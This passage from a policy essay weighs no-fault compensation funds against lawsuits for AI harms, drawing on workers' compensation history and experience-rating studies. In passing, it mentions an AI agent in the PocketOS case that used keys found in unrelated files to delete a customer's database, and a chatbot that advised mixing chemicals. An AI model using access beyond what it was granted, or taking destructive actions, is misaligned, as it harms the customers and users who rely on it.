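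In the model, the developer pays at the moment of the accident. In practice, experience-rated premiums rise only after claims come in, and a firm may care less about costs that are years away. If the developer in the main example discounted future costs by 20% a year and the fund's charge arrived two years after the accident, the cost share would drop from 0.27 to 0.19 and the accident probability would rise from 3.75% to 5.4%. Lawsuits can take even longer. With a judgment that took four years, the accident probability would be 8.3%. When products change quickly, the managers who chose the level of care may also have left before the firm pays.

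Reputation, by contrast, gives a developer a reason to be careful even when a fund charges nothing for accidents. If an accident would also cost the developer $200 million in lost business, its effective cost share would be 0.20 higher under every arrangement. The accident probability would be 2.2% with the lawsuit, 2.1% with the fund and 5% with the flat levy.

The strength of this pressure depends on what customers know. In Shavell's model, if they can see how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for a dangerous one, and firms take the right amount of care even without liability. If they know only the average risk across the industry, no firm can charge more for being safer, and without liability none invests in care. The framing shop is probably closer to the second case, since it can't easily find out how often each developer's agents delete databases. A victim who never bought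 the product can't punish the developer by switching to another.

Several companies may also stand between the developer and the victim. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider selling to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model in their chatbots. Bad chatbot advice hurts the agencies, so they will pay more for a safer model. But the provider may still invest too little in safety because it doesn't capture the full benefit. Making the provider liable leads to a similar result, since it can bargain for higher fees to cover the cost. Tsoy's analysis covers frequent, smaller errors rather than catastrophes. For those errors, it suggests that the size of a charge may affect safety investment more than whether the developer or the business using its model pays it.

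These calculations all assume that the developer weighs costs and risks correctly. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that leading AI developers are racing for market share and that their founders tend to be overconfident. A developer that believes its accident risk is a tenth of the true figure would respond weakly to the threat of a lawsuit or to an experience-rated fund. A premium based on someone else's estimate would correct for that error if the estimate was more accurate.

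Victims can prevent some accidents too. The framing shop could keep a backup that the agent cannot reach, and it has a reason to do so because the fund leaves $10,000 of its loss unpaid. But partial payment also reduces the developer's cost share, unless the fund charges the developer more than it pays the shop.

Good records make it easier to preserve both the developer's and the patient's incentives to be careful. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI systems that act as doctors. Liability for the system's errors can work well if the medical record can distinguish them from a patient's failure to follow instructions. Otherwise, the payment that gives the developer a reason to improve also protects patients from the consequences of their own choices.

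Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks users' incentives don't matter much when AI causes physical injuries, because they are already weak. Health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so users have little financial reason to choose safer ones. He proposes a federal no-fault system modeled on workers' compensation, and argues that it could deter harm better than negligence law where the company can prevent injuries at the lowest cost and the remaining risk is insurable. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is more doubtful. Strict liability may reduce risk when negligence is hard to prove, but it also greatly raises what people pay to be insured against injury, possibly by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

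Logue would not extend the no-fault system to AI that gives financial advice. Market crashes hit many customers at once, and the developer can't prevent them, so it would face an enormous bill after every crash, however good its advice had been.

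## Did accidents rise or fall when no-fault schemes replaced lawsuits?

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states replaced most injury lawsuits against employers with workers' compensation. This is the closest historical test of what might happen if a no-fault fund replaced lawsuits over AI. The states switched in different years, so economists can compare accident rates in states with the new law to rates in states where injured workers still had to sue.

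The results differed by industry. Deaths from factory machinery seem to have fallen, while deaths in coal mines rose.

### How much more employers paid

The switch raised what employers paid for injuries. Fishback and Kantor estimate that families of workers killed on the job had previously received about half a year's earnings on average, counting the many who received nothing. Under the new laws nearly every family received something, and in most states the payments were worth between two and eight years' earnings. In New Jersey, whose law many other states copied, the family of a man who had earned $14.83 a week received $6.67 a week for nearly six years.

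After no-fault compensation replaced lawsuits, expected payments for injuries of all kinds were 1.7 to 4 times as high as before. Wisconsin employers paid injured workers about 25 cents for every $100 of wages in 1906 and 82 cents in 1913, after the switch. At the Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia, a state with unusually low benefits, payments rose from 97 cents to $1.70 per $100 of wages.

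Whether an employer had more reason to prevent accidents depended on how much of this cost its insurer passed on. If a Wisconsin employer had previously paid all its damages itself, an injury now cost it at least as much as before if its premium rose by at least 30% of the cost of each additional claim. At Stonega, where payments rose by about three-quarters, the break-even figure was 57%. Insurers in this period matched premiums to an industry's record more accurately than to a single firm's, so some employers may have fallen below these thresholds.

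Employers also recovered part of the cost of no-fault compensation by paying lower wages. When a state adopted it, hourly pay fell by about 2% in coal mining and 1.6% in lumber, but barely changed in the unionized building trades. One estimate for coal implies that the lower wages covered employers' entire additional insurance cost.

Lower wages did not necessarily remove the incentive to prevent accidents. A mine could pay lower wages because its workers now had better insurance, but it still saved money on claims or premiums by having fewer accidents. Fishback and Kantor's formal model gives the same result, as long as the extra pay workers demand for danger does not rise at an increasing rate as the danger grows.

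### Machinery deaths and mining deaths

The economist James Chelius studied deaths from machinery accidents, excluding motor vehicles, in 26 states from 1900 to 1940. He counted them from standardized death certificates, which doctors filled in whether or not anyone claimed compensation. About 87% of these deaths happened at work. Fishback and Kantor report that he found lower death rates under workers' compensation, after accounting for differences in state safety rules.

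He divided the deaths by each state's whole labor force, which is a poor guide to how many hours people spent near dangerous machines. He tried to correct for this by comparing each state's rate with the national rate, but machine use and working hours did not change at the same pace everywhere.

In 1992, Buffum reanalyzed the same deaths, adding information such as the share of workers in mining, in unions and in large firms. Using Chelius's statistical model, he found the same reduction. With other reasonable models, the reduction was smaller, and he could not rule out that the law had no effect. The evidence therefore suggests that the law reduced machinery deaths, but does not prove it.

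In coal mining, by contrast, Fishback found that death rates were 28% higher under workers' compensation. He studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and controlled for coal prices, strikes, mining regulations, the use of cutting machines and the number of days the mines were open. Buffum found a 19% increase in a sample he built independently. Both had better data than Chelius because federal agencies recorded all mine deaths and the hours miners worked.

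In an earlier version of the coal study, Fishback separated the laws by who provided the insurance. Death rates were 23% higher where a state fund was the only insurer and 20% higher where a state fund competed with private companies. Where there was no state fund, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. State funds may have done less to make dangerous mines pay more, but the estimates do not test that explanation.

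The same studies also covered employers' liability laws, which kept lawsuits but removed some of the employer's defenses. Deaths changed in the same direction under these laws as under workers' compensation. Chelius found fewer machinery deaths. In coal mining, Fishback found 20% more deaths, or one more a year for every 965 miners, and Buffum found 25% more. Buffum also found that accidents on interstate railroads fell after a federal law weakened the railroads' defenses.

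Making lawsuits easier to win and replacing them with no-fault payments both moved costs from workers to employers, and the two changes had similar effects within an industry. This similarity is probably the most useful result for designing an AI fund. How much cost moved, and who could respond to it, may have mattered more than whether a court or an insurer handled the claim.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments, however. Fishback and Kantor report in *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* that workplace risk was rising in the years before the switch and that courts were already limiting employers' defenses. A state might have switched because its accidents were getting worse. Fishback also notes that some early laws, including the first ones in Ohio, Illinois and California, were voluntary for employers. If some employers stayed out, the measured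 effect of those laws would be smaller than the true effect on employers who joined.

### Better reporting could explain part of the increase

Once workers could expect payment for an injury, they had much more reason to report it. In the *Appendixes* to their book on the subject, Fishback and Kantor (2000) found that states recorded two to ten times as many serious nonfatal accidents after the switch to no-fault compensation. At Stonega, reported serious accidents rose from 29 to 61 per million tons of coal, while deaths per ton stayed roughly constant. Counts of nonfatal injuries are therefore a poor measure of whether work became safer in these years, so the historical studies rely on deaths.

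Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, but changes in reporting can still affect the count. Ohio tightened its reporting rules in 1910 and then introduced workers' compensation. Between 1910 and 1912, its factory inspectors' count of serious nonfatal accidents rose from 795 to 7,344, and their count of deaths from 163 to 195. That 20% rise in deaths is about as large as the effect Buffum found in coal. Some of it may reflect a real increase in accidents or a larger workforce. Fishback and Kantor accept that better reporting could also account for some of the increase in mining deaths.

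### Why mines differed from factories

Fishback and Kantor attribute the opposite results to differences in who could prevent accidents cheaply. In a factory, the employer could put guards over blades and gears, and a foreman could watch the whole floor. When injuries began to cost employers more, these precautions became worth paying for. Workers may have become somewhat less careful because they were better insured, but the employers' precautions more than offset this.

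The most important precautions in a coal mine were up to the miner. According to *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, miners worked in separate rooms where supervision was difficult, and mines paid most of them by the ton. A miner had to stop loading coal to set timber props under the roof. If he waited until the car was full, he earned more that day but risked a roof fall.

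Under the old law, a miner injured through his own carelessness would probably have received little or nothing. Workers' compensation paid him regardless. Because an injury would no longer leave their families with nothing, some miners worked faster despite the danger. This is moral hazard on the victim's side. It could increase deaths even though no miner expected to die, because the same roof fall might bruise one man and kill another.

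The mining companies did respond to the higher cost of accidents. Stonega emphasized safety training and first-aid teams more, which lowered its premiums. But to stop roof falls, the companies would have had to hire enough supervisors to keep checking every room, and they found it cheaper to pay the claims. A foreman who could meet 60 factory workers in two hours might need a whole day to visit 60 miners.

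A frictionless market would avoid this result. In *The Control of Industrial Accidents*, Chelius describes a case in which careful work prevents an accident more cheaply than new machinery. If the employer has to pay for the accident, it can offer workers part of the savings in exchange for being careful, so they take the cheaper precaution whoever is liable. But the employer has to be able to tell who was careful. Mine operators could not easily check when a miner set his roof props, although they could easily count the tons he loaded.

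One later study fits this explanation less well. Butler and Worrall (2008), in *Wage and Injury Response to Shifts in Workplace Liability*, examined New Jersey railroads from 1900 to 1916, when the federal liability law and then workers' compensation shifted accident costs to the companies. Accident rates fell for three groups of outdoor workers and rose for craft workers in the indoor shops. If only ease of supervision mattered, the shops should have done better than the outdoor groups. Perhaps skilled craftsmen controlled their own tools and pace much as miners did, or perhaps they became more likely to report minor injuries. The results suggest that knowing which industry people work in is a poor guide to who controls the risks.

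### An estimate from 1982

By the 1980s nearly all states required employers to join workers' compensation, so there was little outside the system to compare it with. *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) instead estimated how the death rate at work varied with the benefits workers could expect, using a 1982 national household survey and new federal data on workplace deaths. Its results imply that death rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

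The estimate suggests that by then, at least for fatal accidents, the higher cost to employers prevented more accidents than any loss of care among workers caused. Later studies of experience rating test the effect of employers' costs more directly by comparing firms whose premiums depend on their own claims with firms whose premiums do not.

But the 20% figure extrapolates from existing benefit levels to a world with no benefits, which the data did not include. States with generous benefits may also have been safer for other reasons, such as stronger unions. Because the data cover only 1982, they cannot show what happened when a state changed its law, or how many deaths lawsuits would have prevented if workers had regained the right to sue. The result is stronger evidence that charging employers for deaths prevents some deaths than that a no-fault system deters better than negligence law.

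Studies of less serious injuries often find the opposite pattern. Using 1967 data on 2,627 firms in 13 states, Chelius found that higher benefits were associated with more injuries. He thought extra reporting was an unlikely explanation because the injury figures came from a government survey rather than compensation claims. Fishback and Kantor suggest why both results could be true. A death costs the employer far more than a sprain, so the employer concentrates on preventing deaths. Workers are also less likely to become careless about dangers that could kill them, and claims for minor injuries, such as a sore back, are much easier to exaggerate than claims for deaths.

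### Employers that left the system in Texas

Texas provides a test of the reverse change, from no-fault compensation to lawsuits, because workers there can sue employers that have left workers' compensation. State law also denies those employers the three defenses that defeated many injury suits before the system began. *Opting out of Workers' Compensation* (Jinks, Kniesner and colleagues, 2019) reports that 22% of Texas employers, with 18% of the state's workers, were outside the system in 2016.

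Most large Texas employers that leave workers' compensation set up private plans that pay injured workers without proof of fault. Many also require workers to take negligence claims to arbitration instead of court. For these companies, the Texas comparison is between a no-fault system that bars lawsuits and a private no-fault plan that leaves some of the threat of lawsuits in place. An AI fund that let victims choose between claiming and suing would similarly combine no-fault payments with some threat of lawsuits.

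Morantz (2016), in *Rejecting the Grand Bargain*, studied 15 large companies that had left the Texas workers' compensation system and also operated in other states. She compared their Texas sites with their sites elsewhere, and for ten companies she could also compare the Texas sites before and after they left. In her preferred estimates, which use those ten, the total number of claims did not fall significantly, but claims involving lost wages fell by about a third, and claims for severe, sudden injuries such as amputations, fractures and concussions fell by 47%. The companies' injury costs dropped from about 14 cents to 8 cents per hour worked.

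Taken at face value, the drop in severe injuries suggests that the threat of negligence suits made the companies more careful. The drop occurred even though the private plans often replaced more of a worker's wages than workers' compensation did, and paid from the first day of absence, which should have encouraged claims.

But Morantz had records only of paid claims, so if a company rejected a worker's claim outright, the injury would be missing from the data, however serious it was. The private plans also gave employers more ways to avoid paying. Workers generally had to report an injury by the end of the shift or within 24 hours. Plans could refuse a claim if the worker had broken a safety rule, and could stop paying if the worker missed medical appointments. Workers also had weaker legal protection if the company fired them for reporting an injury.

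Suppose a company's sites had 100 severe injuries a year under workers' compensation, and 53 paid claims a year for such injuries after the company left the system. If the sites were no safer, 47 people a year with injuries like broken bones or amputations must have received nothing. That seems high, so the sites probably did become somewhat safer. But if 20 severely injured workers a year went unpaid, the true number of injuries would be 73, a fall of 27% rather than 47%.

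Jinks and colleagues give more reason to suspect that screening played a part. They studied 846,376 injuries at 25 companies that switched between 2004 and 2016, using the companies' sites in other states for comparison. Medical and wage payments fell substantially and employees returned to work sooner, but the companies also denied a larger share of claims. Litigation did not rise.

Companies also choose whether to leave the no-fault scheme. One that already has safe workplaces has less to fear from negligence suits, so it may be more willing to give up the scheme's protection against them. Morantz partly controls for this by comparing sites within the same company, but a company that left and agreed to share its data may still have been unusually good at managing injuries. However, Jinks and colleagues report that Cabral, Cui and Dworsky found no clear sign that safer employers in Texas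 were leaving while riskier ones stayed.

An earlier study by Richard Butler (1996) compared whole companies inside and outside the system and found no difference in fatal injury rates. Employers can't easily screen out deaths, so this is evidence against the idea that lawsuits make workplaces much safer. But the companies outside the system were smaller and had younger, lower-paid workers, and Morantz points out that in some industries they may have been safer to begin with.

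Her results also don't show how much pressure the lawsuits put on companies. Legal costs, including any court judgments, were a trivial part of the companies' spending and fell after the companies left. But her main figures count only payments made within a year of the injury, so they miss slower cases. A company may also spend more on safety because it fears one very large verdict, even if it never has to pay one.

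### No-fault car insurance

Under no-fault car insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries after a crash, and lawsuits are allowed only over severe injuries. A careless driver is therefore less likely to have to pay for harm done to someone else.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that limiting liability through no-fault laws led to more traffic deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998. A 2010 review by the research organization RAND, *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, found no conclusive effect on safety. The disagreement is understandable because states that adopted no-fault laws may have differed from other states in their roads, traffic enforcement and insurance rules, and drunk driving and car design were changing over the same years.

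Even a firm finding that no-fault schemes had no effect on accidents would be only partly reassuring about AI. Drivers have strong reasons to avoid crashes under any liability rule, because they could be hurt, lose their license or go to prison. An AI developer whose agent deletes a customer's records faces no physical danger, and it may lose little business if other customers never hear about it. Removing liability could therefore weaken a developer's incentive to take care more than a driver's.

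### Who controls the precautions against AI harms?

The contrast between factories and mines suggests testing an AI fund by whether its charges reach whoever can prevent each kind of harm at the lowest cost. Developers, the businesses that deploy their systems, and the people who use them each control different precautions.

A developer has the most control over what its model tends to do. It can train an agent not to use passwords or keys that it finds in unrelated files, as the agent did in the PocketOS case, or require confirmation before any mass deletion. These precautions resemble guards on factory machines, except that one software change can protect every customer. If a fund charged the developer for deletions, the developer would have good reason to take these precautions. The cloud host could also have prevented the PocketOS deletion by requiring confirmation, but a fund that charged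 only the developer would give the host no direct incentive to do so.

The framing shop's backups are more like the miner's roof props. Suppose the shop has a 3% chance each year of losing its database, which would be a $40,000 loss, and a separate backup that would prevent it costs $600 a year. Without a fund, and with a contract that limits its claim to $1,200, the shop expects to lose at least $1,164 a year, so it buys the backup. If a fund pays $30,000 of the loss, the shop's expected loss drops to $300 a year, and the backup no longer seems worth the money.

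If the fund charges the developer the full $30,000 for each deletion, this shop costs the developer $900 a year on average. A confirmation step that prevented the deletion for $200 per customer would be worth adding, and the shop would be safe without a backup. But if the only effective precaution were to have an employee watch the agent, at $2,000 per customer, the developer would pay the claims instead. Deletions that backups used to make harmless would then cost $40,000 each, even though the fund charged the developer in full.

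A fund could reduce this problem by paying less to businesses that kept no backup. Early workers' compensation laws similarly excluded workers who were drunk or had injured themselves on purpose. But the fund would have to investigate whether each condition was met, and a general rule against careless users would bring back the arguments about fault that the fund was supposed to avoid. A short list of simple precautions that the fund could verify from computer records would be easier to administer.

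The deploying business decides what job the system does and who checks its work. The garden center whose chatbot recommended mixing two chemicals could have limited it to questions about plants and opening hours. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications can have a person review the rejections, while the developer may never see the applicants. The developer can also help, for example by training its model to refuse to give dangerous chemical advice. For harms like these, if a fund charged only the developer, the developer would need a way to pass the cost on to careless deployers, such as higher prices or stricter contract terms.

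Many victims have no control over the system that harms them. The customer who mixed the chemicals had some choice, but a job applicant usually cannot inspect or refuse the system that rejects them, and a pedestrian cannot make a self-driving car safer. Paying such people in full would do little to make them careless, so a fund could cover all of their losses while leaving business users to bear part of their own.

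Developers can also automate supervision, which mine owners could not. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can use software to check millions of tasks and can require an agent to confirm that a backup exists before deleting a database. Precautions that would once have needed a supervisor in every room may therefore cost very little, although customers may object to the developer watching their work.

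That advantage disappears when a business downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. The developer may not know what the business is using the model for and cannot make it install a safer version. The developer can test the model before release, but after that it could do little to prevent the accidents it is charged for. Charging the business for harms that depend on how it set up or supervised the model would give it a reason to take precautions that only it can take.

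## Do premiums tied to a firm's own claims lead it to invest in prevention?

A fund can charge a firm for the harm that firm controls only if the charge depends on the firm's own claims record. Workers' compensation insurers set premiums this way, a practice called experience rating, and economists have studied for decades whether it makes workplaces safer. Firms whose premiums depend on their claims usually end up with somewhat fewer claims. It is harder to establish that they have fewer injuries or spend more on prevention.

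### From claims to premiums

An insurer starts with expected losses, E, which is what claims would cost at an average firm with the same payroll in the same line of work. It compares this with the firm's actual losses, A, and multiplies the standard premium by:

M = [Z·A + (1−Z)·E] / E

Z is credibility, the weight from 0 to 1 that the formula gives to the firm's own record as against its industry's average.

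Suppose a firm has $150,000 of claims for every $100,000 expected. If it is small, with a credibility of 0.2, M is (0.2 × 150,000 + 0.8 × 100,000) / 100,000, or 1.10, and the firm pays 10% more than the standard premium. If it is large, with a credibility of 0.8, M is 1.40 and it pays 40% more. The insurer gives a large firm's record more weight because it is based on more claims and is less likely to reflect bad luck.

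Credibility is also roughly the share of each claim that the insurer charges back to the firm. Suppose the $100,000 covers three years, the standard premium equals expected losses, and each claim affects premiums for three years. The extra $50,000 of claims then raises the small firm's premiums by $10,000, or 20% of those claims, and the large firm's by $40,000, or 80%. In the earlier example, where one victim in four won in court, a fund had to charge back about 47% to give a firm the same incentive to take care as lawsuits did. By that measure, the fund would make the large firm more careful than lawsuits did and the small firm less careful.

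### Why a death can cost an employer as little as ten sprains

NCCI calculates the multiplier for employers in most American states. According to its *ABCs of Experience Rating*, it generally uses three years of claims and leaves out the most recent year, because insurers need time to work out what those claims will cost. A premium starting in January 2021 therefore reflects policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and an accident in 2019 raises premiums from 2021 through 2023. Under a similar formula, an AI developer that releases several models a year would have replaced the model that caused the harm long before the developer's contribution to the fund changed.

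The formula also limits the weight of any single claim. In NCCI's illustration, it leaves out any amount above $250,000. It gives the first $18,000 of a claim, the split point most states used in 2021, much more weight than the rest. NCCI reasons that luck largely determines how much an accident costs, and that the number of accidents better predicts a firm's future costs. It expects an employer with ten $5,000 claims to cost more in later years than one with a single $50,000 claim.

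In NCCI's worked example, an employer's counted claims total $100,569, which is 43% less than its expected losses of $176,190, but its multiplier is 1.00, so it gets no discount. This is because the part of its claims below the split was 22% higher than expected, and the formula gives the part above the split a weight of only 14%. Ballast, a stabilizing amount added to both actual and expected losses, also keeps the multiplier close to 1.

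The same figures show how much of an additional accident's cost this employer would pay through higher premiums, again assuming that its standard premium equals its expected losses.

| Additional claims | Total cost | Increase in premiums | Share charged back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten injuries costing $5,000 each | $50,000 | $39,400 | 79% |
| One injury costing $50,000 | $50,000 | $17,700 | 35% |
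| One death costing $500,000 | $500,000 | $39,800 | 8% |

The death raises this employer's premiums by about as much as the ten minor injuries, though it costs the insurer ten times as much. The formula makes sense for predicting future claims, but it gives the employer little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. An AI fund that copied it would give developers a strong incentive to prevent frequent small losses, like the framing shop's, but very little incentive to prevent rare large ones. The fund could give large claims more weight, but it would then sometimes penalize a careful developer for bad luck.

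NCCI has since moved further toward prediction. *NCCI Changes to 2024 Experience Mod Rating Data* (Karas and Bizer, 2024) reports that the split and the limit on a single claim now differ from state to state. According to SAIF's *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement?*, the new method sets the limit so that only the most expensive 5% of lost-time claims exceed it, which lowers the limit in every state. The method also raises credibility for large employers and reduces it for small ones, although the change in the split can offset this.

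Two other rules are meant to stop employers from manipulating their claims records. In most states, the formula counts only 30% of the cost of a claim that involves medical care but no lost wages, so employers have less reason to pay the doctor themselves and keep the injury off their record. A firm also generally keeps its record when it changes owners, and NCCI combines the records of businesses with the same majority owner. An AI fund would need a similar rule, or a developer could escape a bad record by moving its models to a new company.

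### Comparing large firms with small ones

Much of the American research relies on large firms' premiums following their own claims more closely than small firms' premiums do. When a state raises benefits, workers have more reason to claim, but employers that pay for their own claims also have more reason to prevent injuries. Injury rates should therefore rise less at large firms. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (Ruser, 1985) tested this using data from 25 American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. The pattern appeared for injuries overall but was weaker for injuries that kept people off work.

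Lengagne (2014), in *Workers Compensation Insurance*, reviews several other studies with this design, which reached conflicting results. Worrall and Butler found that reported injuries declined more at large firms than at small ones when compensation became more expensive, while Chelius and Smith found no effect of experience rating.

Lengagne also describes a study by Krueger of Minnesota's 1986 change in benefits. Higher benefits were associated with longer absences at firms that bought insurance, but with shorter absences at self-insured firms, which pay every claim themselves. Self-insured firms may have done more to bring people back to work, for example by offering them lighter duties, which reduces the cost of an injury but doesn't prevent it.

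Large firms may be safer for reasons other than their premiums, which weakens all these comparisons. A safety officer costs about the same whether she protects 50 workers or 500, so a large firm might hire one even if its premium never changed.

### When the rules change

Researchers can test this better when the rules change, because they can compare the same firms before and after. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, studied 4,293 firms in British Columbia from 1983 to 1992. These firms' premiums did not depend on their own claims until 1986 or 1987, when a new plan let a firm's record raise or lower its premium by up to a third. If the industry rate was $3 per $100 of wages, a firm could pay between $2 and $4. A firm already paying $4 owed nothing extra for another accident.

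Total claims fell by 8.1% in the industry-level analysis and by 21.4% in the firm-level analysis. The researchers give more weight to the industry result because they had to estimate each firm's number of workers from average wages in the industry. Nearly all the firms joined the plan within a year of each other, so other changes in the late 1980s could explain part of the fall.

In 2004, Ontario substantially increased how closely workers' compensation premiums followed each firm's claims. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) examined 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Claim rates fell after the change, including those for sudden injuries and permanent impairments, but this continued a long-term decline. Experience rating was also associated with lower rates for only some kinds of claims, and only in some periods. The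 researchers suspect that firms were concentrating on managing claims and their costs.

The cleanest test comes from an administrative anomaly in France. Large firms there pay for their own workers' injuries and illnesses, including musculoskeletal disorders such as damaged tendons and bad backs. But the insurance office in one region, North-Picardy, charged few of these disorders to the firms where they arose. In 2004 it recognized 1,536 cases and charged employers for only 441. After the national office intervened in 2007, the number of cases charged to the average workplace nearly quadrupled.

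*Experience Rating, Incidence of Musculoskeletal Disorders and Related Absences* (Lengagne and Afrite, 2015) compared these workplaces with similar ones in four regions that had charged employers properly all along. In the second half of 2008, employers in North-Picardy learned what they were being charged for. By 2009, the number of disorders charged to them had fallen by 15% relative to the other regions, days of absence by 14%, and payments for lost wages by 19%. The drops came from industries where these disorders are common, such as food processing and construction. Small and newly opened workplaces, which the change did not affect, showed no clear difference between regions.

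This design rules out many other explanations, because the change affected only one region and firms did not choose it. But the study counted disorders that the insurer had recognized and charged to an employer, so a firm could lower the number by disputing cases or discouraging workers from reporting them. The speed of the fall also raises doubts, because many of these disorders take months or years to develop, and better equipment would not normally reduce new cases by 15% within about a year. Absences had also grown faster in North-Picardy than elsewhere from 2007 to 2008, so some of the later drop may have been a return to normal.

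### California's 17% figure

The best-known recent estimate comes from California, where employers receive a multiplier only once their expected losses pass a threshold. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,309 employers that had just passed the threshold with 2,644 still slightly below it. Claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% more among the newly rated employers in their first year, and the gap lasted for three years.

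This result is not statistically significant, and the published standard error is consistent with anything from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. Most employers near the threshold have no claims, so a few accidents can change the result. The two groups also differed more than their sizes suggest. During the four years of the study, 72% of the unrated employers had no claims, compared with 56% of the newly rated ones.

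The researchers work for the state's rating bureau, which administers the system they evaluated. California law requires experience rating to provide adequate incentives for preventing losses, so the bureau has an interest in finding that it does. The full report states that the 17% result is not significant, but WCIRB (2023), the bureau's announcement of the study, lists the figure first among its highlights without mentioning this.

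The bureau also made a more informative comparison, between 14,757 employers whose multiplier rose from below 1 to above 1, by 34 percentage points on average, and about 226,000 other rated employers. Claims at the employers whose multiplier rose fell 3% more in the first year and 8% more by the third, and both differences are statistically significant. Their claims involving time off work fell 11% more by the third year.

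A firm's multiplier usually jumps after an unusually bad year, and claims would tend to fall afterward regardless of the premium. The researchers therefore measured the change from a later year, after most of the spike had passed. This removes the effect of one unlucky year, but not of a problem that fades slowly, such as a large group of new hires who have fewer accidents as they gain experience.

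Construction firms responded most, with claims falling 15% more by the third year. Their premiums may not be the main reason, because some construction projects accept bids only from firms whose multiplier is below a set level. In California, a multiplier of 1.25 or more can also trigger a state safety inspection. A contractor with a bad record may therefore lose work worth far more than the increase in its premium. NCOIL, a national group of insurance legislators, included a section on contract bidding in its *Experience Rating Modification Model Act* (2025), which it wrote for states to adopt.

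An AI fund could create similar pressure by publishing each developer's rating. The framing shop could then compare two developers' ratings before choosing an agent. Large customers could refuse to buy from developers whose ratings are above a certain level.

### Small firms and large firms

In California, an increase in the multiplier had the largest effect on medium-sized employers, whose claims fell 8% more than those of similar employers over the three years. The difference was 5% for large employers and 2% for small ones, though the small-firm estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that small firms lack the money and staff to respond. Many large firms had policies with large deductibles, so they were already paying for most of their own claims.

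French evidence is more encouraging about small firms. France bases premiums on the industry average for its smallest firms, on their own costs for its largest, and on a mixture of the two for those in between. It has changed the size limits over time, and the research institute Irdes has used these changes to study the effect on safety. Irdes' *Assurance des risques professionnels* lists a 2018 bulletin in which Lengagne concludes that experience rating helps reduce accidents in small firms. Small firms may therefore respond when the charge is large enough for them to notice.

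"Large" in the California study means a payroll above $880,000 a year, or perhaps 15 workers. The leading AI developers are far bigger, and for common harms they would have enough claims for a fund to charge them nearly the full cost. They would resemble Krueger's self-insured firms more than a typical California employer. A start-up with two claims in three years would resemble a small employer, and even a large developer would have few past claims for rare kinds of harm.

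### Minor injuries, serious injuries and deaths

The fall in British Columbia was entirely in less serious claims. Claims for medical care alone fell by 8.3% and those for temporary disability by 8.5%, but claims for permanent disability rose by 33.3%. Permanent disabilities were rare, at about 1.3 a year per 1,000 workers, but they cost about $30,000 each, compared with $1,800 for a temporary disability and $83 for a claim for medical care alone. At those average costs, the rise in permanent disabilities would have added about $13,000 a year per 1,000 workers, more than the roughly $10,000 saved by the fall in less serious claims.

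Campolieti and colleagues point to the plan's time limit. The plan counted only costs that arose within a 30-month window, and the province assessed less than half the cost of permanent disabilities within three years of the injury. An employer that disputed a serious claim for long enough could keep the pension off its record. The time limit explains why employers had little reason to prevent permanent injuries, but it does not fully explain why the number of those injuries rose. If firms had just made their workplaces safer, serious injuries should have fallen along with minor ones.

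The limit matters for AI because some harms take years to appear. If a hiring system unfairly rejected applicants for three years before anyone noticed, a fund with a 30-month window might never charge the developer for most of the damage.

Deaths are a better test of real safety because they are hard to hide, but they are too rare for most studies to measure a change. The British Columbia sample had about one death a year for every 18,000 workers. The estimated effect was a 13% fall in deaths in the industry data and an 8% rise in the firm data, and neither differs reliably from zero.

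Lengagne reviews two studies that found fewer deaths. Bruce and Atkins found that after Ontario switched from flat premiums to experience rating in 1984, death rates fell by 41% in forestry and 20% in construction. Durbin and Butler found that death rates fell in American states between 1983 and 1992 after changes that introduced deductibles and experience rating. Moore and Viscusi also estimate that workers' compensation reduced deaths. But the Ontario and state studies used totals for whole industries or states, so we can't tell from them whether the firms with the most to gain were the ones that improved. A 41% fall is also surprisingly large when other studies find changes of about 10% in claims.

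### Evidence on prevention itself

A firm's claims could fall because it bought safer equipment, but also because it contested more claims or pressured workers not to file them. Few studies looked directly at what firms did.

Hyatt and Thomason asked employers in British Columbia whether they had invested in prevention or monitored claims more closely from 1994 to 1996. Prevention included safety training, protective equipment, outside consultants and hiring safety staff. According to Lengagne's review, employers that knew about experience rating were 26 percentage points more likely than others to have invested in prevention and 19 points more likely to monitor accident reports and claims. Both differences may overstate the effect of experience rating, because managers who already care about safety are more likely to know how their firm's premium works.

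Surveys elsewhere in Canada had similar results. Kralj asked 500 Ontario employers about their response to the 1984 change, and those whose premiums had risen were more likely to report changing how they managed safety. Thomason and Pozzebon found that experience-rated firms in Quebec did more both to prevent injuries and to manage claims. Campolieti and colleagues cite a study of official records by Hyatt and Kralj, in which experience-rated employers in Ontario appealed more claims.

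Lengagne's French study used workers' reports, which avoids relying on employers who may overstate their own safety efforts. She matched changes in premiums across 396 industrial and construction sectors with a 2005 survey that asked workers about safety training, repetitive tasks, tiring positions, and exposure to dust and toxic products. Sectors where premiums had risen tended to have better working conditions and fewer injuries, after she accounted for differences in their workforces. The survey also asked about any injury that needed care, even a minor one, so employers could not improve the injury figures by disputing claims.

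This is the most direct evidence that experience rating changes the work itself. However, the study compares whole sectors in a single year, and sectors with rising premiums may also have been under pressure from unions or inspectors. The journal version, *Experience Rating and Work-Related Health and Safety* (Lengagne, 2016), calls for more research on how firms respond.

### How strong is the evidence?

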